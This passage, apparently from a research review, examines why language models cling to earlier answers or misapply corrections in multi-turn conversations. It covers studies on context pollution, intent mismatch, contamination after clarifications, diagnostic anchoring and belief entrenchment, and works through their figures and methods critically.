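In the two Gemma models, the two errors largely cancelled out. After opposing advice, their average confidence was closer to the ideal when they could see their first answer than when they could not. Hiding earlier answers could therefore make a model less stubborn but also more vulnerable to bad advice. GPT-4o's reaction to disagreement was much stronger than its tendency to keep its first answer. Even when it could see that answer, it changed it in 83.8 percent of trials with opposing advice.

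Kumaran and colleagues published a later version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, with the same two main findings. The confidence a model states may be a poor guide to either error. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that stated confidence reflects how committed the model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

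### Removing the replies from real conversations

A one-letter answer about latitude is far simpler than most replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with five to ten exchanges, and had four models write replies with different amounts of the history in the context. Three were fairly small open models, and the fourth was GPT-5.2. Besides the full history, the researchers tried four reduced versions:

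- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each earlier reply (assistant omission)
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply
- only the most recent exchange and the new message
- only the new message

GPT-5 compared each result with the reply that the same model wrote from the full history. One researcher checked 80 of its quality verdicts and agreed with 74.

Replacing the full history with summaries made replies about as good or better for three of the four models, as did keeping only the most recent exchange. Leaving out the assistant's earlier replies did so for only one model. Deleting everything but the new message made replies worse for all four.

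The earlier replies in this comparison came from the original conversations, so other chatbots had written them. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw its own earlier replies, which better tests whether a model's replies make its later ones worse. Omitting the model's own replies improved quality for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but reduced it for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2.

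Leaving out a model's earlier replies often does little harm because many messages don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of users' later messages as self-contained, such as a request to describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film. On those, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without the earlier replies. Another 30.5 percent gave concrete feedback on earlier work, and 33.1 percent referred to it without saying what to change. One user who had asked for references wrote, "The second one is not working," which a model can't interpret without its earlier list. On both kinds of follow-up, the version without earlier replies won only about 40 percent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30 percent for GPT-5.2.

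Removing the model's earlier replies helped more when the user's messages contained everything the model needed. On 103 of the arithmetic problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces, it recovered part of the lost accuracy. Different instructions might have recovered more, because the prompt that explained the placeholders included an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message, which in these problems is just the last piece of the question.

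In one problem, John cuts up an 80-foot tree. He can use 80 percent of it, each 4-foot log gives five planks, and each plank sells for $1.20. That makes 64 usable feet, 16 logs, 80 planks and $96. When Qwen3-4B was given the tree's height, it assumed a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume. It kept using that figure in later turns and got 16.3 logs and $97.80. Without its earlier replies in the conversation, it got $96.

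Most of the error in this example comes from a slip in the first calculation, which gave 44.2 cubic feet instead of 43.6. Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter, but the diameter cancels out when the model divides one volume by another. The model reused the 44.2 figure in later turns without checking it, so the example still shows an earlier reply causing a later mistake, though through a calculation error rather than a wrong assumption.

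### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for the harm done when errors or habits from a model's earlier replies carry over into later ones. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators. When the user supplied a different essay and asked for an abstract, the model included both books again, although the essay mentioned neither.

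Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 of the conversations to estimate how common such errors are. It found pollution in 14.3 percent of the replies and 39.3 percent of the conversations. The most common type, with 39 cases, was "intent override," in which the model follows an assumption or plan from an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. There were also 30 cases of reused code errors and 27 of repeated factual errors.

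Long contexts can also harm performance regardless of their content. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers regenerated the replies that had these three types of pollution, after replacing the earlier model turns with unrelated text of the same length. Claude Haiku 4.5 found no pollution in any of the new replies.

This result is weaker than it seems. The labelling instructions define pollution as harm from the content of earlier replies, and a random Wikipedia passage contains no relevant error that could carry over. The researchers also regenerated only the replies that the labeller had flagged. Some of those might have come out clean on a second attempt with the original history, but the researchers didn't test this.

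*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) expresses context pollution as an inequality. If *U* stands for all the user's messages so far and *A* for the model's earlier replies, then, on average over many conversations,

P(correct | *U*, *A*) < P(correct | *U*)

This inequality means that a model is less likely to answer correctly when it sees the user's messages and its own earlier replies than when it sees the user's messages alone. An ideal reasoner would never satisfy the inequality, because it could ignore anything unhelpful. If the replies contain only conclusions drawn from the user's messages, the two probabilities should be equal.

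The inequality holds for the arithmetic problems, where the user's messages contain the whole task, but it reverses when the model's replies contain information that exists nowhere else. In tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that require software tools, the tool results appear only in the model's turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that omitting those turns reduced every model's success rate to zero.

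### Whether the model misreads the user instead

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a rival explanation for the losses in sharded conversations. They argue that the model is able to do the task but misjudges what the user wants. They divide the probability of a reply *R*, given the context *C*, into two parts:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

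The sum runs over every intention *I* the user might have. The term P(*R* | *I*) describes how the model carries out a request it has understood, and P(*I* | *C*) describes how it works out the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues think the model fails at the second step. People write short, incomplete messages, and a model trained to be helpful fills the gaps with what an average user would mean. It may also mistake a user's fragmentary correction for a sign that its assumptions were right.

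Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for a second model, the assistant, to answer. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7 percent with complete instructions (though the four scores listed average about 91), 48.5 percent when the instructions came in pieces, and 72.6 percent with the mediator. Forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem, because helping a model remember did much less. With instructions in pieces, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 percent on its own, 56.5 percent with a system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation, and 73.9 percent with the mediator.

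The improvement could also come from removing the assistant's earlier replies, so it doesn't show that misread intent is the main problem either. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few examples. Under the published rules, it must use only what the user provided and ignore the assistant's responses, so the assistant sees the rewritten request without its own earlier replies.

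Other results distinguish the two accounts better. Models lost little accuracy when Laban and colleagues gave them all the pieces of a task in a single list. If the pieces were too vague to convey what the user wanted, models should have done poorly with the list too. Liu and colleagues argue that the context lacks crucial information, but this is true only until the user sends the last piece. In Huang and colleagues' arithmetic test, accuracy improved even though nobody had clarified the user's messages. In the latitude experiment, the user's intent was clear throughout, yet showing Gemma its own answer still made it overconfident.

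Evidence also suggests that earlier replies can cause a model to misread the user. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a system in which a separate model writes down what the user has asked for. When that model could see the earlier replies as well as the user's messages, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no intervention. Instructing it to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap.

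One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows how closely the two problems can be connected. A user asked how much tea there was at the start of a party if four students drank 1.5 quarts each and 10 quarts remained. GPT-5.2 calculated 16 quarts, or 4 gallons. The user then added that 16 students each drank 2 quarts. GPT-5.2 replaced the old group with the new one and answered 10.5 gallons, when counting both groups gives 12. The model misunderstood what the user meant, but it added the groups correctly when its earlier replies were omitted.

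Misjudged intent is still a good explanation for a model's first guess, made before it has any replies to reread. It explains less when the user's aim is clear and only the evidence changes, as in the chest-pain case, where the clinician wants a diagnosis throughout. A more direct test would give the assistant the mediator's rewritten request but leave its earlier replies in the context. If misread intent were the whole problem, those replies would no longer make its answers worse.

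## When a correction is patched onto the old reading

Even after a user explicitly corrects the model's first reading, the model can accept the correction, make the changes it calls for and still deliver work that follows the old reading. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "Help me polish this memo for tomorrow's review." The model takes "review" to mean a board meeting and rewrites the memo for executives, with strategic framing and an upbeat tone. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem, a meeting to work out why a software release failed.

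The model acknowledges the correction and adds root causes and remedial steps. But the new draft still presents the failure as a learning moment and is vague about the operational details engineers need. The model has patched the board memo when it should have started again. Lin and colleagues call traces of the old reading "contamination", and they count leftover wording, ideas and structure. The model is unlikely to have forgotten the correction, because it is short, explicit and recent.

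### Early posterior collapse

Lin and colleagues describe the error in terms of probability. Let *z* stand for one possible reading of the task and *D*ₜ for the conversation so far. While the request is ambiguous, the model should spread its belief over several readings. When a clarification *c* arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

P(*z* | *D*ₜ, *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *z*, *D*ₜ) × P(*z* | *D*ₜ)

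Call the board-meeting reading *z*⁻ and the postmortem reading *z*⁺. Hardly anyone who wanted a board memo would send that clarification, so the probability of *z*⁻ should fall to about zero. In early posterior collapse, the model behaves as if it had been certain of *z*⁻ before the clarification, and *z*⁻ keeps influencing its work afterwards:

P_eff(*z*⁻ | *D*ₜ, *c*) > 0

The subscript stands for "effective" and marks a probability that an observer infers from the model's behaviour rather than measures inside the model.

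The model's attachment to its first reading is better described as a strong leaning that the correction only partly removes than as a literal "collapse." Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a reading that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. A model that was certain of the board meeting would therefore never add the root causes.

Lin and colleagues also suggest a formula for contamination, in which φ measures how strongly an output *y* supports a reading:

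*C* = max(0, φ(*y*, *z*⁻) − φ(*y*, *z*⁺))

Their own memo could score zero on this formula, because a draft that is mostly a postmortem supports *z*⁺ more than *z*⁻ despite the leftovers. They allow other ways of detecting traces, and their experiments relied on a model's judgement.

### Order and contamination

The main experiments used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each began with a request that had several plausible readings, and a later message clarified which one the user meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, including its own.

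Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 50.0 to 42.8 percent when the ambiguous request came first, but was 54.2 percent in the full version. Yet the model satisfied almost the same share of the explicit constraints in all three versions, between 74.1 and 74.3 percent. That would fit the memo example, where the model makes every change the user asks for but the memo as a whole is still wrong. But "success" is a broad verdict from a model judge, and it may have dropped for reasons unrelated to the old reading. Contamination did not rise steadily across the three versions for both models.

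Lin and colleagues accept that general brittleness in following instructions may cause the order effect, as may recency and position. A simple preference for the latest message seems an awkward explanation, because it should help when the clarification comes last. But it could still do harm if the model treats a short final message as the whole request. They base their stronger claim on small follow-up experiments, in which telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions reduced contamination. They tested only two Gemini models and used a model as the judge, so they also want replications with other model families and human judges. They chose Gemini 2.5 because it had stable public versions, although newer models were in preview.

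The type of task made a large difference when the ambiguous request came first.

| Type of task | Success | Mean contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

These contamination scores are low. In a related comparison with ordinary conversation histories, only 1.2 percent of answers scored 2 or more. If 1 is the lowest score for a contaminated answer, at most about a quarter of the coding answers were contaminated. Three quarters of the coding answers failed, so at least two thirds of the failures would have had some other cause.

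### Acknowledging without revising

A model's acknowledgement of a correction is a poor guide to whether it has revised its work. Lin and colleagues measured the two separately. In coding, the models acknowledged 93.5 percent of corrections and revised their work in 86.4 percent of cases, so they acknowledged a correction without acting on it in 7.1 to 13.6 percent of cases. In planning, the two rates were 96.4 and 93.3 percent. In writing, the models revised their work more often (94.3 percent) than they acknowledged the correction (84.0 percent).

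*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes coding assistants that keep writing a function the user no longer wants, occasionally next to a comment saying it has been removed. In the test, the user asks for several extra empty functions in a program and later withdraws one of the requests. A program, rather than a model judge, then checks for the unwanted function. Qwen3-8B still included it in 1.1 percent of cases when the user had originally asked for two extra functions, and in 40.3 percent when the user had asked for eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included it in about 600 attempts each. With requirements this simple, the problem may be confined to weaker models.

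A model can keep an accurate record of the user's wishes and still not follow it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to list, before each reply, which formatting rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. For the kinds of rules used in training, the list was entirely correct on 92 percent of turns. Yet among rules that a reply would rarely satisfy by chance, the model still followed 25.8 percent of the withdrawn ones, up from 11.0 percent before the training. Training the model to follow rules had apparently made withdrawn rules harder to drop. A further round of training, which contrasted replies that obeyed a withdrawn rule with replies that did not, reduced the figure to 4.2 percent.

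The same mismatch occurs with rules that still apply. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) classifies a model as "knows but violates" when it can restate the user's constraints with at least 80 percent accuracy but its final proposal stretches or breaks one of them.

### Why code is worst affected

Suppose a user asks for a program to manage customers' phone numbers, and the model assumes that each customer has only one. It creates a single database field, a function that returns one number and a search that expects one result. The user then says that customers can have several numbers. The quick fix is to add a second field, but this fails when a customer has three numbers. A proper correction changes the database, the function and everything that calls it. In a memo, by contrast, the model can often correct the mistake by replacing one sentence.

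Lin and colleagues attribute the high contamination in coding to early assumptions becoming part of a program's interfaces, data formats and control flow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same process in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out longer tasks. The user's correction is in the transcript, but the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still follow the earlier assumption, so with each new instruction the agent has to repair work that keeps reproducing the mistake. Failed tests can expose some wrong assumptions, but others become entrenched in the partial code.

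The explanation is plausible, but the results by task type don't establish it. They cover only conversations that began with the ambiguous request, so the success rate in coding may be low because the coding tasks were harder.

In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote several conversation histories for each of five tasks from real software projects. All the histories for a task ended in the same requirements. In the direct version, the user stated the requirements once. In others, the user repeated them, split them over two messages, replaced an old requirement or cancelled a temporary one. The agents read the entire history before they started, and every run began from a fresh copy of the project, with no half-written code. Wu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and agent software.

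The agents succeeded in 78.8 percent of runs with the direct version and 78.7 percent on average with the other four. When the user had replaced an old requirement, they succeeded in 81.1 percent. An outdated requirement apparently did little harm on average when the agent had not yet built anything on it. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' account, but five tasks are too few to be conclusive.

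Wu and colleagues put more weight on a different result. They grouped the runs into matched sets, with one run per history. The agent succeeded with the direct version in 100 complete sets, but in 35 of those it failed with at least one of the other four versions. Chance could account for many of these failures, because agents vary from run to run and each set had four more chances to fail. The agent failed 19 times when the history simply repeated the requirements and only 8 times when it replaced an old one, so the result isn't evidence that stale requirements in particular cause failures.

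### Changes that the user accepts or rejects

A model that sticks to its first reading should do badly when the user changes a requirement and well when the user considers a change but keeps the original. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* compares these two situations on 414 tasks covering tool commands, code, database queries and arithmetic. All the tasks come from the set that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces.

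In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. After the number of bags comes up, the user suggests two bags instead, then either accepts or rejects the idea. The correct total is $150 if the user accepts and $300 if not. In another version, the user asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags and changes nothing. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models.

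| What the user does | Everything in one message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| States the original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Asks two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Scores fell 36.30 points when the task was spread over several messages. They fell another 5.55 points with an accepted change, or another 8.06 with a rejected one. Most of the extra loss from an accepted change may have little to do with the correction, since two clarifying questions alone lowered scores by 4.43 points. The models solved 90.9 percent of the changed tasks when a single message stated the new version directly, so the changed tasks were not much harder than the originals.

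Anchoring does not easily explain the larger loss after a rejected change, because in that case the first reading is correct and the model goes wrong by dropping it. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more, when the difference is $6.

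*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* proposes "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which a model treats whatever the conversation mentions as a current requirement. This confusion can also produce errors that look like anchoring. In one example, a user allocated half of a $2,400 paycheck to retirement savings and 20 percent to a car payment, then changed the 20 percent to 21. Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20 percent and reported $720 left over instead of $696.

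Across ten models, the rejected proposal appeared in 59.6 percent of the new errors that followed a rejection, and the replaced requirement appeared in 31.0 percent of those that followed an accepted change. The check counted any mention in the final answer, including in explanations and code comments, so some of those answers may have failed for other reasons. Even with this broad count, more than two thirds of the new errors after an accepted change didn't mention the old requirement.

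Accuracy fell further as rejected proposals accumulated. In four of the models, four rounds of proposal and rejection lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of clarification. A single rejected proposal also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the whole task was in one message. In that case there were no earlier replies from the model in the context, so the mention of the rejected proposal must have caused the errors by itself.

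After accepted changes, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 93 percent on code and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 86 percent, which is better than Lin and colleagues' account would predict. But every change to a coding task only renamed the required function and left the program's logic and data formats alone. These tasks therefore could not test whether the models would rebuild a program after a deeper correction.

### Revising a detail and switching tasks

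*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft study, separates a change of detail from a change of task. It builds a conversation backwards from a benchmark question with a known answer. By the last message, the user wants exactly what the original question asked for, so the benchmark's own checks can score the result.

Before that, the user's wishes can change in three ways. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The full test includes two changes of each kind over seven turns. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy, in percent, with each kind of change alone and with all three together.

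| Changes during the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details added | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

When details were revised, GPT-5.5 scored two to four points lower in three of the areas, but in software repair it solved two more of the 50 tasks than it had from a single message. In arithmetic and database queries, switching tasks did much more harm than revising details. After a switch, the model has to drop the old goal but keep the details that still apply, which is harder than replacing one value with another.

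All nine models in the study lost accuracy on arithmetic when the conversation contained all six changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fell from 98.0 to 82.0 percent. Three models, including GPT-5.1, solved none of the software tasks in that condition. These zeros are weak evidence that the models kept to an old reading, because GPT-5.1 often reached its limit of 100 tool calls per turn and spent most of them searching files.

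The number of turns doesn't explain the losses. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0 percent on arithmetic in four-turn conversations with three changes. Its score was nearly the same, 87.5 percent, after adding three turns that only repeated earlier messages, but it fell to 82.0 percent in seven-turn conversations with six changes. Letting the model reason before each reply made no meaningful difference.

The size of the losses depends heavily on how researchers write the conversations. When details arrived gradually, GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower in Tack and colleagues' arithmetic conversations, but GPT-5.6-Luna scored 18 points lower in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. Tack and colleagues' users stated each value exactly, in fixed phrases, over just three turns. In the other study, a language model played a hurried user who paraphrased one detail at a time.

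Tack and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.1 understood what the user wanted by asking it to state the user's current request after each turn of the arithmetic conversations. It was right 96 percent of the time when the user had revised two details and 82 percent when the user had switched tasks twice. Misreading the request therefore accounts for some of the errors after a switch.

They then gave GPT-5.5 a correct and complete statement of the current request at every turn after the first, while leaving the rest of the conversation in the context. In database conversations with two switches, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent from a single message. That gap is only five questions out of 100, but accuracy also stayed below 80 percent with every other combination of changes. Something in the earlier conversation apparently still interfered, even when the model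 no longer had to work out what the user wanted.

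## When contrary evidence is ignored or explained away

A user who reports a contrary finding, unlike one who corrects the model, doesn't say outright that the model's first reading was wrong. For example, a clinician might report unequal arm pressures without saying that the heart attack diagnosis was wrong, so the model has to work that out from the pressures.

The model may never mention the blood pressure readings. It may list them among the findings but recommend treatment for a heart attack without assessing which diagnosis they support. Or it may explain them away, for example by attributing them to the patient's age. All three errors lead to the same diagnosis, but they may need different fixes. Prompting the model to list every finding could help if it overlooked one, but probably not if it explained the finding away.

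### Cases that differ in one finding

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for all three failures with 5,383 pairs of nearly identical written cases covering 49 diseases. It is named after the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for applying a familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one. The first case in each pair, the control case, supports one diagnosis. The second, the trap case, replaces the finding that separates this diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes correct.

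In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his oxygen is low. Someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is a collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has had a blood clot in a deep vein, which makes a clot in the lungs the correct diagnosis. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

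A wrong answer to the trap case could simply mean that the model lacks the medical knowledge. Chen and colleagues therefore count only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the control case correctly:

bias trap rate = (control correct, and same diagnosis repeated for the trap) / (control correct)

The table shows this rate for six of the 17 models and systems they tested. The last two columns follow from their accuracy figures.

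| Model | Control correct | Of those: old diagnosis repeated | Of those: trap correct | Of those: some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |

A trap rate near 50 percent doesn't by itself prove that the old diagnosis strongly influences a model, because a model that narrowed every case to the two rival diagnoses and chose between them at random would also score 50 percent. But random choice would not explain why GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis nearly twice as often as it found the new one, or why Gemini 2.5 Pro did so three times as often.

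Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the control cases and still had trap rates above 50 percent. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't support this well. When they solved the control case, Claude and GPT-5 were equally likely to solve the trap case. Claude's trap rate was lower only because more of its wrong answers were a third diagnosis rather than the trap diagnosis.

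Faulty cases explain few of the errors. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1 percent valid. Chen and colleagues did make the test hard by starting from cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. That may be why even the best general models solved only about half of the control cases.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro screened the trap cases by judging whether each one pointed to its intended diagnosis, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of them agreed. When the same three models had to make the diagnosis themselves, they solved fewer than a third of the traps whose control cases they had solved. They apparently recognise what a finding means more easily when they are given the diagnosis than when they have to come up with it.

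### What GPT-5 did with the decisive finding

To see how the errors arose, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 read the written reasoning of three models, including its own, and classify the mistakes. Human experts checked a sample and largely agreed with the classifications. In about 35 percent of GPT-5's own errors, its reasoning did not mention the decisive finding. In 43 percent, it mentioned the finding but analysed it too little. In the other 22 percent, it explained the finding away, for example by inventing a mechanism that reconciled it with the wrong diagnosis.

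The 43, 22 and 35 percent are probably all shares of GPT-5's total errors, since they add up to 100, although the paper describes the first two as shares of only those errors in which GPT-5 had acknowledged the finding. If so, GPT-5 had noted the decisive finding in almost two thirds of the cases it got wrong. The 35 percent could overstate how often GPT-5 missed the evidence entirely, because the errors were sorted by what the model wrote, and a model may take account of a finding without writing about it.

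Each case arrived in a single prompt with no previous diagnosis in the context, so none of these errors is anchoring on an earlier turn. The models gave the wrong diagnosis because the patient resembled a typical case of it. Chen and colleagues cite a study of clinical problem-solving by Kim and colleagues (2025) as evidence of the same reliance on familiar patterns. In a conversation, this reliance could produce a model's first interpretation and continue to support it, even if the model's earlier replies had no effect on its later ones.

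### A contrary fact in a later message

A test of whether models revise an answer has to present the contrary evidence after they have given it. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built 900 conversations in which facts arrive one at a time and a program works out the correct answer after each one. Most of the objects have made-up names, so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world.

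In an example in the style of the benchmark, the user says that the Zibber is red, that red objects are generally made of titanium, and that titanium objects are generally heavy. The user then asks whether this supports the claim that the Zibber is heavy. The correct answer is yes, because the general rules apply until something contradicts them.

The program weakens the claim by breaking one link in the chain, with a message that either denies a property ("The Zibber is not made of titanium") or states an exception ("The Zibber is an exception to this rule"). The expected answer then changes to no. Other messages support the chain, add something irrelevant, or report a disagreement between two experts, one of whom the user has described as more reliable.

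Sadhu and colleagues look at the turns where the model's previous answer was yes. The model should repeat that answer after a supporting fact and change it after a weakening one. They subtract accuracy after weakening facts from accuracy after supporting facts and treat the difference as a measure of confirmation bias. The table shows results for chains of general rules. Its last column covers only questions whose correct answer changed between the first turn and the last.

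| Model | Correct after a supporting fact | Correct after a weakening fact | Ended on its first answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 4.7% |

GPT-5.1's 3.5 percent applies only to this kind of task. In a second kind, where subcategories inherit a category's properties unless the user blocks one, GPT-5.1 was right after 71.2 percent of weakening facts. Sadhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning and told every model to output only one word, so GPT-5.1 could not work through a chain of 10 or 20 rules in writing.

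Thinking mode nearly eliminated the difference for Qwen3-32B. Its accuracy after weakening facts rose from 30.7 to 87.3 percent, although its accuracy after supporting facts fell by more than nine points. In the diagnostic test by Feng and colleagues, thinking had made models answer too early far more often. The two results are compatible, because a model that reasons at length may answer sooner when it can choose when to answer, and still be better at checking whether an old answer holds. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it replies, but it was right after only a fifth of the weakening facts.

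### Inertia, doubt and bias

The difference between the two accuracy figures is a crude measure of confirmation bias. A model that always answered yes would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every weakening one, so it would get the highest possible bias score without weighing any evidence. Turns in which a model had answered no and then received a supporting fact could help distinguish the two, because a biased model would resist the new fact, while a model that merely favours yes would accept it. Sadhu and colleagues leave such turns out of the analysis.

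A second problem is that the scoring counts "unknown" as an error when the expected answer is no. But a model that moves from yes to "unknown" has revised its belief, and in everyday reasoning that would often be correct. If the Zibber isn't made of titanium, it might still be heavy for some other reason.

Both Llama models often answered "unknown". GPT-5-mini was wrong after four fifths of the weakening facts but ended on its first answer in only 2 percent of the questions whose correct answer had changed, so it may also have answered "unknown" often. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without thinking ended on their first answer in over 40 percent of those questions, which is much stronger evidence that these two models kept an earlier conclusion.

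Sadhu and colleagues also measured the opposite error, in which a model changes its answer after being given an irrelevant fact. If the user asks about one branch of a family of categories, a fact about a neighbouring branch should not change the answer. In the easier conversations, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36.2 percent of such facts, and GPT-5.1 after 0.9 percent. GPT-5.1 was the worst of the ten configurations at revising a conclusion about the general rules, but among the best at keeping a conclusion when the new fact was irrelevant.

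### Labelling the evidence correctly

After each answer about the general rules, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether the latest fact had strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 percent of the weakening facts, but it had answered the question about the general rules correctly after only 20.3 percent of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 percent. This looks like the second of the failures in *MedEinst*, where the model mentions a finding but the finding doesn't affect its conclusion.

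The accuracy figures for these models show only that their answers were wrong. They do not confirm Sadhu and colleagues' description of the models as recognising that a fact weakens the claim while still answering yes. A wrong answer could also have been "unknown", which is consistent with then replying "weakened". Qwen3-32B without thinking is a better example, because it labelled 80.3 percent of the weakening facts correctly and often kept its first answer.

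Even that result depends on the order of the questions. Sadhu and colleagues reran six models with the question about the effect first. Qwen3-32B then labelled only 41.4 percent of the weakening facts correctly, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 97.0 to 26.4 percent. The models had apparently based the label partly on the answer they had just given. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which had the widest gaps between label and answer, were not among the six.

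Having the models first give a one-word verdict on the new fact did not make them more likely to revise, either. The gap between supporting and weakening facts stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew for the other five models. For Qwen3-32B, it grew from 67.0 to 81.6 percentage points. One Gemma model had no gap in the original order but a gap of 25.9 points when the verdict came first.

### Changes of mind that an observer can predict

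*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that, unlike the tests described so far, doesn't need a correct answer to compare with the model's. It uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, rational reasoners can't expect their own belief to rise or fall. If they expected the next piece of evidence to make them more confident, they should be more confident already.

The proof takes one line. Let *H* be a hypothesis, and let *e* stand for each result that the next test might give:

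Σ P(*e*) × P(*H* | *e*) = Σ P(*H* and *e*) = P(*H*)

The left side is the average of the possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, and the right side is the present belief. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale.

The chest-pain case shows how this works. Once the clinician has reported the tearing back pain, the probability of a heart attack is 67 percent. Suppose that arm pressures are unequal in 5 percent of heart attacks and 40 percent of torn aortas, which gives the same likelihood ratio of 8 as before. The chance of finding unequal pressures is then

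(0.667 × 0.05) + (0.333 × 0.40) ≈ 0.167

or one in six. If the pressures are unequal, the probability of a heart attack drops to 20 percent. If they are equal, it rises to 76 percent. The average of the two, weighted by one sixth and five sixths, is 67 percent. The clinician should expect a small rise much more often than a fall, but the fall would be large enough to balance it.

It follows that, over many questions, a reasoner's starting belief should not predict how that belief will change. To test this, He and colleagues fit a straight line:

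Δ*b* = β₁ × *b* + β₀ + ε

where *b* is the belief at the start, Δ*b* is the change in it and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. It should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Suppose two reasoners each consider four questions and start from the same beliefs.

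| Belief at the start | Change, reasoner A | Change, reasoner B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.50. To get the slope, one multiplies each change by the distance of its starting belief from 0.50, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared distances, which is 0.20. For A this gives

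(0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03) / 0.20 = 0.35

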